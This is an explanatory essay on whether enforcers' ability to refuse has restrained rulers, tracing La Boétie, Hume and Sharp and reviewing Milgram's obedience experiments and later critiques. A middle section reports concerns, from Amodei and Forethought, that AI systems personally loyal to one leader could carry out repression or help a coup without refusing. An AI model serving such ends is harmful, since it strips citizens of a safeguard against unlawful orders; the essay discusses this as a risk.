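# Willing perpetrators and how far disobedient enforcers ever restrained rulers

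## The claim that rulers depend on willing enforcers

Rulers who govern by force need other people to apply it. A president who orders arrests relies on police officers to make them, and one who orders a crowd off the streets relies on soldiers to do the shooting. An enforcer is a soldier, police officer, militia member or official who carries out a ruler's coercion. Because enforcers can disobey, many political thinkers have concluded that no ruler, however brutal, is entirely free to do as he likes. The enforcer check is the restraint a ruler faces because his enforcers may refuse, shirk or change sides. People disagree about how strong that restraint has ever been, and the question is now practical because governments have begun to use AI systems in surveillance and war.

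### From La Boétie to Gene Sharp

Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, wrote the classic statement of the claim around 1550. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like anyone else, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He concluded that they could bring the tyrant down without fighting him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, comparing the tyrant to a colossus that falls under its own weight when its pedestal is removed.

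That argument concerns a whole population. Later in the essay, La Boétie turned to the people who do the ruler's work, and he was much less hopeful about them. Five or six intimates keep the tyrant in place, he wrote. Six hundred people profit under those six, six thousand more hold offices under the six hundred, and the chain continues until it ties millions to the tyrant. Besides obeying, these people guess what the ruler wants and act on it before he speaks. He thought that nearly as many people gain from a tyranny as would prefer to be free. But the same helpers were also a danger to the ruler, and by his account guards killed Roman emperors more often than they saved them.

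Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that even a despot depends on the opinion of his guards. The governed are always stronger than their governors, so governors have only opinion to support them, by which he meant the belief that the government is useful, and the belief that it has a right to rule and that property is rightly held. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". Opinion in this sense need not involve conscience, since a guard who merely thinks that any likely replacement would be no better already holds one of the beliefs Hume had in mind. Hume treated fear as secondary because one man can physically overpower only a few others, and people fear a tyrant because they presume that others will obey him.

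Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, developed this claim into a full theory. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (Sharp 2013), an abridgement of his 1973 book *The Politics of Nonviolent Action*, lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills, the habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions, meaning punishments. He argued that all six depend on cooperation, even punishment, since somebody has to find and punish the disobedient. Punishing people also doesn't get the work they refused done, so a ruler who shoots men for refusing to dig a ditch still needs someone to dig it.

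Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, calls this claim the consent theory of power and sympathetically criticises it for treating obedience as a matter of individual will. Regimes tie people to themselves by handing out favours, drawing officials into corruption, and compromising others by having them help to repress a minority. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone is somebody's superior and somebody else's subordinate, so dividing people into rulers and subjects doesn't help much in identifying who could stop a particular action.

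Another weakness of the theory is that Sharp counts the obedience of frightened people as a kind of consent. That makes it true more or less by definition that all government rests on consent, and implies nothing about how often enforcers withdraw it. Sharp (1990) made a more substantive claim in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, arguing that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people disobey and how much he depends on them. Machines could change that dependence. A ruler who owns a digging machine loses nothing when the diggers refuse to work, so the theory itself implies that disobedience restrains rulers less as they need people less.

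### Refusing, shirking and the fear of refusal

The check is most visible when enforcers openly refuse to obey, as when an officer declines to pass on an order or a regiment goes over to the crowd. Defection is the general word for enforcers withdrawing their obedience, which can mean anything from staying in barracks to joining the opposition. A mutiny is collective disobedience by troops for any motive, including unpaid wages. In a loyalty shift, the military as an institution refuses to use large-scale force for the ruler but does not seize power itself. Loyalty shifts matter most in what scholars call the dictator's endgame, a mass and mainly nonviolent uprising that the police cannot contain, so that the ruler's survival depends on the army.

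Enforcers can also do the job badly. Sharp mentions assistants who carry out orders inefficiently, and police and soldiers who grow lax. An enforcer might aim high, lose a file, or arrive after the crowd has gone home. Shirking is much safer than refusing because it is hard to prove. For the same reason it spreads poorly, since comrades can't join in if they don't notice it. A ruler may also be able to make up for it by sending more men.

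Bureaucratic friction is different from refusal to obey. A large bureaucracy is slow even when everyone in it means to obey. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, lists that slowness as a separate constraint on governments. A government could lose either constraint and keep the other.

Enforcers can restrain a ruler without ever disobeying, because a ruler who expects his troops to disobey may not send them. Sharp allows for this when he writes that power can be a reserve that has influence merely because it exists. But he also observes that rulers who have long been obeyed do not always foresee mass disobedience, and a ruler who doesn't foresee it won't be restrained by it.

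Expecting refusal does not necessarily make a ruler gentler. He can ask less of his enforcers or change them. Measures that protect a ruler against his own armed forces, such as rival units, purges and preferential pay, are called coup-proofing. A ruler who took the danger seriously enough, and had the money, might end up with more obedient troops than he started with.

### Why an enforcer would refuse

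People who value the enforcer check usually have conscience in mind. An enforcer refuses conscientiously when he disobeys because he thinks the ordered act is wrong, not because it is dangerous or badly paid. But conscience can also lead enforcers to obey. Sharp gives seven reasons why people obey: habit, fear of punishment, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference, and lack of confidence in themselves. For a ruler's own agents, he emphasises moral obligation and self-interest. A policeman may fire on a crowd because he believes it is his duty. Hume noticed something similar in political factions, whose members will abandon ordinary honour and morality, without shame, to serve their party.

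Self-interest keeps a well-paid guard at his post, but it also leads him to leave once he decides that the ruler is going to lose. La Boétie warned favourites that even if they survived their master, they would have to answer to the next one. The difference between self-interest and conscience matters to a ruler because he can raise a soldier's pay far more easily than he can change what the soldier thinks is murder.

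The remaining reason is a belief about what other people will do. A soldier can expect punishment if he refuses alone, but may expect none if his whole battalion refuses with him. Sharp makes the related point that general obedience makes the few who disobey easier to catch. A small change in one soldier's caution can therefore decide whether a whole unit refuses. Suppose ten soldiers differ in how many comrades must refuse before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first man refuses, the second follows him, then the third, until all ten have refused. If the second man is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, nobody joins the first man and the unit fires, even though only one man's scruples have changed.

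It is risky to infer men's motives from what their unit did, because a unit that shot at a crowd may have contained almost as many reluctant men as one that didn't.

### Would obedient AI remove a safeguard?

An AI enforcer is an AI system that does coercive work people do now, such as surveillance, arrest decisions or armed force. People feared that such machines would free rulers from depending on human enforcers before the technology existed. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones within a very few years. The forecast was wrong about the date, but her argument doesn't depend on it. She wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, in a passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). She argued that even a totalitarian ruler whose main instrument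 is torture needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could end that need.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The medical historian Mike Magee quotes his argument that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Amodei thinks AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limits. Forethought extends the worry to democracies, arguing that once AI replaces officials, officers and soldiers, nobody remains to refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. It cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) also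 starts from the premise that rulers depend on people.

It is close to certain that a machine that always obeys will not refuse an order. But this argument also includes the historical claim that human refusal restrained rulers a great deal, and we can't tell from one Korean example how often commanders in other countries obeyed.

A sceptic can answer that the safeguard was always weak because rulers never had trouble finding people to carry out repression. A perpetrator is a person who takes part directly in killing or grave violence against civilians, and a committed perpetrator is one who does so willingly and repeatedly, without needing pressure. If committed perpetrators were always easy to find, then AI would make repression cheaper or faster without removing much of a limit on it. The best early support for this view comes from La Boétie, who wrote that tyranny attracts the ambitious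 and the greedy, and that the tyrant's guards put up with his abuse so long as they may abuse people more helpless than themselves. Even Sharp, who has faith in disobedience, grants that part of a population often stays loyal and that the ruler can use loyal police and soldiers against everybody else. The strength of the sceptic's argument depends on how many perpetrators a ruler needs. If a massacre takes only a small share of the available men, the scruples of the majority won't prevent it.

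The sceptic's case doesn't account for La Boétie's emperors, though. Men who are willing to kill villagers may still be unreliable servants. A guard may torture prisoners for ten years and then abandon a ruler who seems likely to lose, or murder him. The large number of willing perpetrators is strong evidence that conscience gave victims little protection, but weaker evidence that rulers had nothing to fear from their own men. That fear could also restrain a ruler.

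Other people accept that human conscience has restrained rulers and think developers could build AI that does the same. Forethought is in this group as well as among the worried, because it fears AI that has no constraints or is personally loyal to one leader. It favours work on law-following AI, which means training the systems that governments use to follow the law and not just instructions. A more modest rule would only bar them from helping to undermine the constitutional order. Forethought acknowledges that somebody has to decide which laws count and how a system should judge whether an act would break them, and that a system that refuses too readily is no use to a legitimate government. A harder problem is that a dictator writes the laws, so an AI that followed them would be his enforcer.

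The hope also combines a claim about people with a claim about machines, and either could be true without the other. Developers might build machines that refuse to commit atrocities even if people seldom refused. If the ruler chose how to train the machines, it would be no comfort that people had often refused.

### What different kinds of evidence can test

Laboratory experiments on obedience, above all Stanley Milgram's, can test how ordinary people respond when an authority tells them to hurt somebody, and the experimenter can change one condition at a time. But the volunteers carry no weapons and face no court martial, and no ruler is trying to guess what they will do. Court records from killing units can show what happened to men who declined to take part, which bears directly on whether the rest acted under duress, though defendants had every reason to say that they did. Interviews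 with perpetrators get closer to motive, but they usually take place years later, and the perpetrators are also tempted to excuse themselves. Counts of perpetrators have the narrower use of showing how large a share of a population a mass killing requires, which is the number the sceptic's case depends on.

When a ruler holds back because he expects his enforcers to refuse, there is no event to count, so this restraint is much harder to observe. The closest evidence is the record of what rulers spent on purges, rival guards and special pay. A ruler who keeps a second army to watch the first clearly distrusts the first, but he may fear an ambitious general more than soldiers who would refuse orders on moral grounds.

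Cross-national data can show how often armies abandoned rulers who faced mass protest, and under what conditions. But such data omit rulers who backed down early because they expected refusal, which makes disobedience look like a weaker check on rulers than it was. They also omit protests that never began because everyone knew the army would shoot, which makes the check look stronger. Case histories can trace how refusal spread from one unit to the next, but historians write more about the days when troops changed sides than about the days when they fired as usual.

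Tests of AI systems can measure whether particular models carry out harmful orders under particular conditions, but they can't settle what a model would do after a government retrained it for its own purposes.

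## What the obedience experiments found

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a social psychologist at Yale University, told 780 people they were taking part in a study of memory. He wanted to know how long ordinary people would go on hurting a stranger because a man in authority told them to. Many went on to the end, and his work became the best-known laboratory evidence that rulers can count on obedience, though the experiments also show what makes people stop.

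### The procedure

Milgram advertised in a local newspaper for people of all occupations, offering $4 for an hour's work and 50 cents for travel. Only 296 people replied, so he also wrote to several thousand residents listed in the telephone directory. Nearly every version of the experiment used men between 20 and 50, in a fixed mix of manual workers, office workers and professionals.

Milgram (1963) described the first version in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. Each participant met a second volunteer, who was really an accountant Milgram had trained for the part. The experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, said that he was studying how punishment affects learning, and that one of them would be the teacher and the other the learner. They drew slips from a hat to assign the roles, but both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role. He watched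 the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

The shock generator had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The learner received no current, but each participant felt a real 45-volt shock before he began. He then read out word pairs and tested the learner's memory of them. For every wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and press a switch, moving up one each time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one.

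In this first version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 and then stopped answering, and the experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. Later versions used recorded protests, which Milgram described in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*. The learner grunted at 75 volts, shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful, and demanded at 150 to be let out. By 270 volts he was screaming. In the version that became standard, the learner also mentioned a heart condition beforehand and fell silent after 345 volts, according to *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024).

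When a participant balked, the experimenter had four replies, or prods, to use in order:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the participant still refused after the experimenter's fourth prod, the session ended and Milgram counted him as defiant. Otherwise it ended after three shocks at 450 volts, and Milgram counted him as obedient.

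In the first version, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Milgram had asked fourteen Yale psychology students to predict the result, and on average they guessed that 1.2 percent would reach 450 volts. Many of the men were plainly distressed. They sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter. In a version where the men could hear the learner shouting to be released, 25 of 40 still obeyed to the end.

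### What made people stop

Milgram ran 23 versions in all. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the counts against his handwritten records. The table gives the two versions just described, followed by those most relevant to enforcers.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65.0% |
| Learner in another room, protests aloud | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
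| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40.0% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30.0% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15.0% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 | 20.0% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10.0% |
| Two fellow teachers press for obedience | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
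| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

In 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, 323 of 740 people (43.6 percent) obeyed to the end. This count, by Haslam and colleagues, leaves out two versions in which continuing meant disobeying the experimenter. All 40 participants in those versions stopped when he told them to. Milgram chose the versions, and a different selection would have produced a different average, so the pooled rate isn't an estimate of how obedient people are in general. It is lower than the famous 65 percent, though, and in 12 of the 21 versions most people refused at some point.

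Very few participants seem to have wanted to hurt the learner. When they could choose the level themselves, their average maximum was 82.5 volts, well below the point at which he first complained aloud, and only one man went to the top. The others needed orders and supervision. When the experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone, some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while telling him they were following the procedure. Sharp described the same shirking among a ruler's assistants, and it suggests that a ruler who can't supervise his men gets less out of them than he thinks.

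The result was much less encouraging when participants only read out the word pairs and someone else pressed the switch. Of these 40 participants, 37 continued to the end. A police state employs many clerks, drivers and radio operators who never touch a prisoner. If they behave like these participants, a ruler has to worry about refusal mainly among the few who hurt prisoners themselves.

In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram tested how seeing others refuse affects obedience. Each participant sat at the shock generator with two confederates posing as fellow teachers. One confederate quit after the 150-volt shock, citing the learner's complaints, and the other quit after 210 volts. The experimenter then ordered the participant, who had been giving the shocks, to continue alone. Of 40 participants, 36 refused to finish, compared with 14 of 40 in the ordinary version. Milgram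 thought nothing else he tried had undermined the experimenter's authority so effectively.

The break-off points suggest that the second refusal mattered more than the first. Before the second confederate refused, 13 participants had stopped, compared with 8 by the same voltage in the ordinary version. Another 12 stopped as soon as he refused. This is roughly what one would expect if many people will disobey only once enough others have, like the soldiers with different thresholds in the earlier example. It isn't proof, because the learner's protests were also getting worse, but nobody in the ordinary version stopped at the voltage where he refused.

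Most of the defiant participants, 27 in all, said they would have stopped even without the confederates. The ordinary version of the experiment suggests that about 14 of the 40 would have, so perhaps half of those 27 were wrong about themselves. Testimony from real enforcers has the same problem. A man who says his conscience made him refuse may be sincere and still not know how much the men who refused before him influenced him.

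Obedient companions had much less effect, raising the number who finished from 26 to 29. Some participants continued even when their companions defied the experimenter. One participant said that because two people had already left, he felt a special duty to help the experimenter finish.

### Later repetitions

Ethics committees would no longer allow the full experiment, so the American psychologist Jerry Burger repeated only part of it in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). As FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* explains, he reproduced the version with the heart condition up to the learner's protest at 150 volts. The cut-off makes sense because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point went on to 450 volts (26 of 33 in the ordinary version). Burger screened out volunteers whom the stress might harm and ended each session once the participant had shown whether they would go on. Of his 40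 participants, 28 were ready to continue past 150 volts, slightly fewer than the 33 of 40 who did so in Milgram's ordinary version.

Burger also had 30 people watch another teacher refuse first, and 19 of them still went on. This is the best evidence against overstating the effect of Milgram's defiant group. But Burger used one refuser where Milgram used two, and he had that person quit at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to be let out. A lone objector who quits that early may look squeamish. In Milgram's data, too, the first refusal alone led rather few people to stop.

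Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used the same cut-off in a Polish study published in 2017, in which 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. That is at least as much obedience as Milgram found half a century earlier, although neither repetition can show how many people would have continued to 450 volts.

One way to study the whole sequence is to replace the human victim with a virtual one. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues asked people to give shocks to a computer-generated woman. Of the 23 participants who could see and hear her, 17 gave all twenty shocks. Everyone knew she wasn't real, yet their bodies showed signs of stress as she protested.

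Other researchers have used real shocks, much milder than Milgram's imaginary ones. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers, or 3.3 percent, had refused one psychologist's orders in such studies, 21 of them out of concern for the other person. She therefore had difficulty finding enough disobedience to study. The very low rate partly reflects how little harm the shocks did, so it doesn't show what the same people would do to somebody who was screaming.

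Researchers are still varying the design. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reports that participants who also taught the learner could be less obedient than those who only tested him, which adds evidence that obedience depends on the job people think they are doing.

### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Gina Perry, an Australian historian of science, went through Milgram's papers and tapes at Yale and came to distrust his account, as did several other scholars. One complaint, for which Russell summarises the evidence, is that the experimenter did not keep to the four prods. Early on he stopped after the fourth prod, but in the later version with women he told one participant to continue 26 times. In another session he left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on. Women obeyed at the same rate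 as men, 26 of 40, but if the experimenter pushed them harder, we can't learn much from the comparison.

These departures made obedience more likely, so they can't explain why so many people refused when their companions did. But they do make small differences between versions of the experiment less reliable as evidence.

Milgram also designed the experiment to produce a high obedience rate. In trials beforehand, with a wall between teacher and learner, virtually everyone went up to the highest shock. He added the learner's pounding on the wall because he needed some people to refuse in order to measure anything. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues on such grounds that he constructed his dark conclusion about human nature and that later readers treated it as settled. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes 65 percent as a fact about people. But it is less reassuring about rulers,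 because they can also adjust the conditions until their men obey.

The most damaging criticism is that many participants guessed that nobody was being hurt. Milgram reported in 1963 that, with few exceptions, participants believed the shocks were real. He later reported that 80.1 percent had fully or probably believed it. Milgram never published an analysis by his assistant, Taketo Murata, that compared participants' belief with their behaviour. Perry and three colleagues reworked it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than the rest. Perry told Dolan that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, 2019).

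Milgram's follow-up questionnaire gives the numbers behind the dispute. Of the 369 people who said that they had fully believed in the shocks, 139 went to 450 volts, or 38 percent. Of the 91 who thought that the learner was probably or certainly not getting any, 58 did, or 64 percent. People in between obeyed at a rate of 47 percent. (Perry's multiple looks larger than this gap, probably because it compares odds and not shares.)

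Participants who doubted that the shocks were real were more likely to obey, but doubt explains less of the obedience than the critics suggest. Of everyone who answered the questionnaire, 44 percent had obeyed. If they had all obeyed at the same rate as those who fully believed the shocks were real, the figure would have been 38 percent. The answers may also be unreliable, because Milgram sent out the questionnaire after the experiments, when people who had obeyed to the end had a strong motive to remember having doubts.

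Interviews recorded straight after the sessions avoid some of that hindsight. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, and 72 percent of the obedient participants said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed, as Jarrett (2017) reported in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. This could also be an excuse, and some of the remarks don't mean that the speaker had seen through the trick. One man said that the experimenter would have stopped him if it had been that serious. He trusted the experimenter to know where the limit was, just as a policeman might trust his superiors to decide how much force is too much.

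Russell argues that the experiments didn't depend on participants fully believing that the learner was being hurt. The participants couldn't see him, so even a sceptic couldn't be sure that the screams were fake, and pressing the switch meant gambling with another man's safety. One suspicious participant refused for this reason, saying "I can't take that chance." Russell's argument is a good basis for morally judging the people who went on, but it does less to show that the experiments measure how many people will do what they know to be cruel. It is easier to press the switch when you suspect the screams are fake than when you are certain somebody is in pain.

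Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) offer a broader defence in *True believers*, arguing that disbelief can't easily explain what participants did in the original experiments and the many repetitions, or how they described the experience. The distress of Milgram's participants seems to support them, but people were also distressed by shocking the computer-generated learner, which they knew wasn't a real person, so distress may not show that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real.

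More recently, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied 136 recordings to see what participants did between shocks. Petrova (2026) described their results in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. No obedient participant followed this procedure properly throughout. Obedient participants broke it in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually refused, counting only the sequences before they quit. The obedient participants' most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. The experimenter seldom corrected them.

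Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory study had broken down and that the experimenter's silence helped trap people in pointless violence. The tapes can't show why participants talked over the screams. Some may have been trying not to hear them, which would be odd if they were confident that the whole thing was staged.

### From the laboratory to armed enforcers

Milgram expected the differences between his laboratory and a war to make real enforcers more obedient than his participants. He pointed out that his experimenter, unlike a general, could not enforce an order, and that volunteers for a memory study feel little of a soldier's urgency or dedication. No one had spent years teaching the volunteers to despise the learner, either. His expectation seems right as far as it goes.

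Other differences suggest that soldiers may be more likely to disobey than the participants were. The sessions lasted about an hour and took people by surprise, so participants had no chance to sleep on what they were doing or talk it over with anyone they trusted. Soldiers in a barracks can do both. Obedience also fell as the victim came closer, and among the versions that varied the victim, it was lowest when he was a friend or relative. Soldiers who face a crowd from their own town may feel a similar reluctance, but a ruler can often send troops from another province.

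Milgram also had to take whoever answered his letters, while a ruler can dismiss the men who refuse and promote those who obey. Even the four participants who continued after both their companions had walked out would be enough to staff an interrogation room. The average obedience of ordinary people may therefore matter less to a small secret police force than to an army facing a crowd, where the ruler needs most of the men to act at the same time.

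The experiments also leave out the danger that enforcers pose to a ruler, since a participant could stop giving shocks but couldn't overthrow the experimenter or join a rival.

Milgram's experiment with refusing companions is his most relevant to the enforcer check, but it is also where his setup differs most from an army. His two confederates moved to other chairs and faced nothing worse than an argument, so the participant could see that disobedience was safe. An army officer can have the first man who refuses arrested or shot in front of the others. Milgram never tested how many people would follow a refuser they had seen punished that way.

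## Why participants in the obedience experiments went on

Milgram's results show how often participants went on, but psychologists still disagree about why. One explanation is that people will do what any legitimate superior tells them, in which case a ruler only has to keep the chain of command intact. Another is that people have to believe in what they are doing, so a ruler must also convince them, which is hard for some causes. Some of the evidence suggests instead that participants trusted the experimenter not to let anyone come to serious harm.

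### The agentic state

Milgram tried several explanations in his early papers before settling on one in his 1974 book. He proposed that people who face an authority can enter an agentic state, in which a person "defines himself as an instrument carrying out the wishes of others" (quoted in Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022, *Engaged followership and toxic science*) and no longer feels responsible for what he does. Milgram also thought that such people focus so hard on doing the job well that they lose sight of its consequences. Either claim could be true without the other; for example, a participant could hear every scream and still feel that the experimenter was responsible.

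The evidence goes against the claim about attention. Participants were most likely to break off when the learner protested most strongly, so they were evidently listening to him. Some of those who continued kept the shocks as short as they could, or emphasised the right answer when they read out the choices. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) measured this emphasis in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. Forty male students sat opposite a computer-generated learner and read out lists of words in which capital letters marked the right answer. They emphasised that answer more than a comparison group of 20 men who read the same lists with no learner present, so the capitals alone can't explain the emphasis. Only six of the 40 asked to quit, so most of them were trying to help the learner while they went on giving him shocks.

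Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues say this refutes the theory of the agentic state. It does refute the idea that obedient people stop noticing the victim, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they feel responsible, since someone who thinks he has no say in the matter might still whisper a hint.

The theory relies on a general tendency to submit to authority, which also doesn't explain why obedience ranged from 0 to 100 percent across Milgram's versions of the experiment, or why two men in the same version, with the same experimenter, did different things. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out that Milgram had no independent evidence that participants felt their responsibility pass to the experimenter. He inferred the agentic state from the obedience it was supposed to explain.

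### Engaged followership

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher developed the main rival theory, called engaged followership. (Nick Haslam, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, is a different person.) They argue that people harm others under orders because they identify with the authority and its cause. In Milgram's laboratory the cause was science, which the experimenter represented, and the learner was a fellow member of the public. On their account, the participant obeyed whichever of the two he identified with more. The theory resembles La Boétie's picture of the tyrant's eager helpers.

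If this theory is right, obedience should rise in versions that make participants identify more with the experimenter and fall in those that make them identify more with the learner. Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, tested this by giving social psychologists and students Milgram's descriptions of 15 versions and asking how far each would make them identify with either man. Milgram had found more obedience in the versions that scored high for the experimenter and less in those that scored high for the learner. This is suggestive, but nobody had asked Milgram's participants whom they identified with, and the social psychologists probably knew some of his results already.

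Milgram also moved the experiment from Yale to commercial premises in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, where 48 percent of participants went to 450 volts, compared with 65 percent at Yale. Supporters of the theory cite this drop because the setting looked less scientific. But with only 40 people in each version, the drop could easily be chance, and almost half the participants still obeyed without Yale's name behind the request.

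The experimenter's prods are a more direct test. If participants were obeying commands, the prod most like a command should have worked best. In Burger's partial repetitions, 64 percent of those who heard "Please continue" did so. "The experiment requires that you continue" worked on 46 percent, "It is absolutely essential that you continue" on 10 percent, and the prod most like a command, "You have no other choice, you must go on", on nobody. But people heard that last prod only after resisting the other three, so they had probably already made up their minds.

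Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority*, avoided this problem by giving each participant only one of the prods. They recruited 100 volunteers for an online study, 25 for each prod, and asked them to choose a negative word to describe the group of people in each of thirty pictures. The groups became steadily more likeable, from the Ku Klux Klan in the first picture to a family walking in a park in the last, so the task became more and more unpleasant. After each picture, participants saw their prod and clicked to continue or stop.

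People who read that the experiment required them to continue went further than people who read that they had no choice, but also further than people who read only "Please continue". The study is therefore better evidence that giving a reason increases compliance than that giving an order reduces it. It also can't show that the reason has to be scientific. Haslam and colleagues had independent judges classify the prods beforehand, and the prods that sounded most scientific also sounded most like justifications. The task was also very different from hurting someone who is begging you to stop, since participants were only calling a family lazy on a web page.

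Another reason not to apply the failure of the fourth prod to soldiers is that the prod, "You have no other choice," was plainly untrue in Milgram's laboratory. Participants told the experimenter so, and one replied, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America." A conscript who hears the same words from an officer with a pistol may have good reason to believe them.

*Obedience without orders* (2018) makes a different objection, that obedience doesn't require direct orders. It describes a participant who completed the experiment without receiving any. This fits how most people use the word. A policeman who comes to work and makes the arrests on his list is obeying, even if nobody has to insist. On this view, the failed prods show what happens once obedience is breaking down, but do little to explain the participants who never needed prodding.

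Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, got closer to the original experiment by using fourteen professional actors. Each actor worked with a film director to create a character, and knew only that the character had volunteered for a psychology experiment. The researchers put them through five of Milgram's versions in a rebuilt laboratory. All fourteen went to at least 195 volts, and the average maximum was 301 volts. The experimenter eventually told ten of them that they had no choice, and nine of those ten stopped at once.

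Afterwards the actors rated how strongly their characters had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. The gap between the two ratings predicted how far they went, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match). Identification with the experimenter alone had a correlation of only 0.36, which could easily be chance in such a small group. Identification with the learner alone had a correlation of −0.59, so sympathy with the victim seems to have mattered more than loyalty to the authority. Because the ratings came after the event, an actor whose character had walked out in protest would naturally report that the character felt close to the learner. But if the pattern is real, it is useful to a ruler, who may find it easier to stop his men from sympathising with a crowd than to make them believe in his government.

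Using the same picture task, Birney and colleagues told some participants that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science. They expected people to go further for neuroscience, the more prestigious of the two. In their first study, with 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group completed an average of 22.8 of the 30 pictures and the social science group 18.1. A second study with a broader sample found a much smaller gap, 27.5 against 25.8. That gap appeared only after the researchers excluded 124 of the 520 participants because they had misunderstood the task or might have, and there was no effect with everyone included.

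A third study, with 382 people, found no difference either. The researchers suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, and participants did rate the two fields as equally important. If so, people who thought the study more scientific should still have gone further, but a fourth study of 306 people found a correlation of only 0.01. The researchers did find an indirect link, because people who thought the study scientific were happier to have taken part, and those who were happier completed more pictures. Most participants in the last three studies completed all thirty, which left little room for an effect to show. Even so, the one clear result in the theory's favour came from postgraduates, many of whom were studying science.

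The remaining evidence comes from participants' replies to Milgram's follow-up questionnaire. *'Happy to have been of service'* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2015) examines the replies in Yale's archive. The researchers were struck by how pleased people were to have taken part. One participant told Milgram to continue his experiments "as long as good can come of them", adding that the world needed every bit of goodness. Haslam and colleagues conclude that the experimenter had convinced participants that they were contributing to something progressive.

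By the time the participants wrote, however, Milgram had explained the real purpose of the experiment and praised them for helping science at some cost to themselves, so their letters may only show that the praise worked. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, themselves say that the praise protected participants against doubts about what they had done and made them readier to support further work of the same kind. Rulers can also tell men after a massacre that they have served their country. Such praise might make the next massacre easier, but it doesn't explain why the men took part in the first one.

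### What participants said straight afterwards

If people had continued for the sake of science, many would probably have said so when asked. The 91 interviews that Hollander and Turowetz analysed are better evidence of this than the letters, because the man who played the experimenter conducted them immediately after the sessions. Forty-six were with people who had gone to 450 volts. Of these, 72 percent said the learner hadn't really come to harm. Jarrett reports that just under 60 percent said they had been following instructions, and about 10 percent said they were keeping to a bargain, having taken the money. Participants could give more than one reason.

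Only 11 of the 46 participants who finished (24 percent) mentioned the importance of the experiment, even though Hollander and Turowetz counted such remarks as generously as they could. Across all 91 interviews, including the 45 with people who had refused to finish, six people used the word "science" or "scientific".

In *Explaining Milgram* (Hachette Learning), Hollander and Turowetz argue that the participant was in a confusing situation, with one man demanding to be let out and another telling him to carry on. They say obedient participants resolved the confusion by treating the situation as normal and acting as if the learner wasn't really being hurt.

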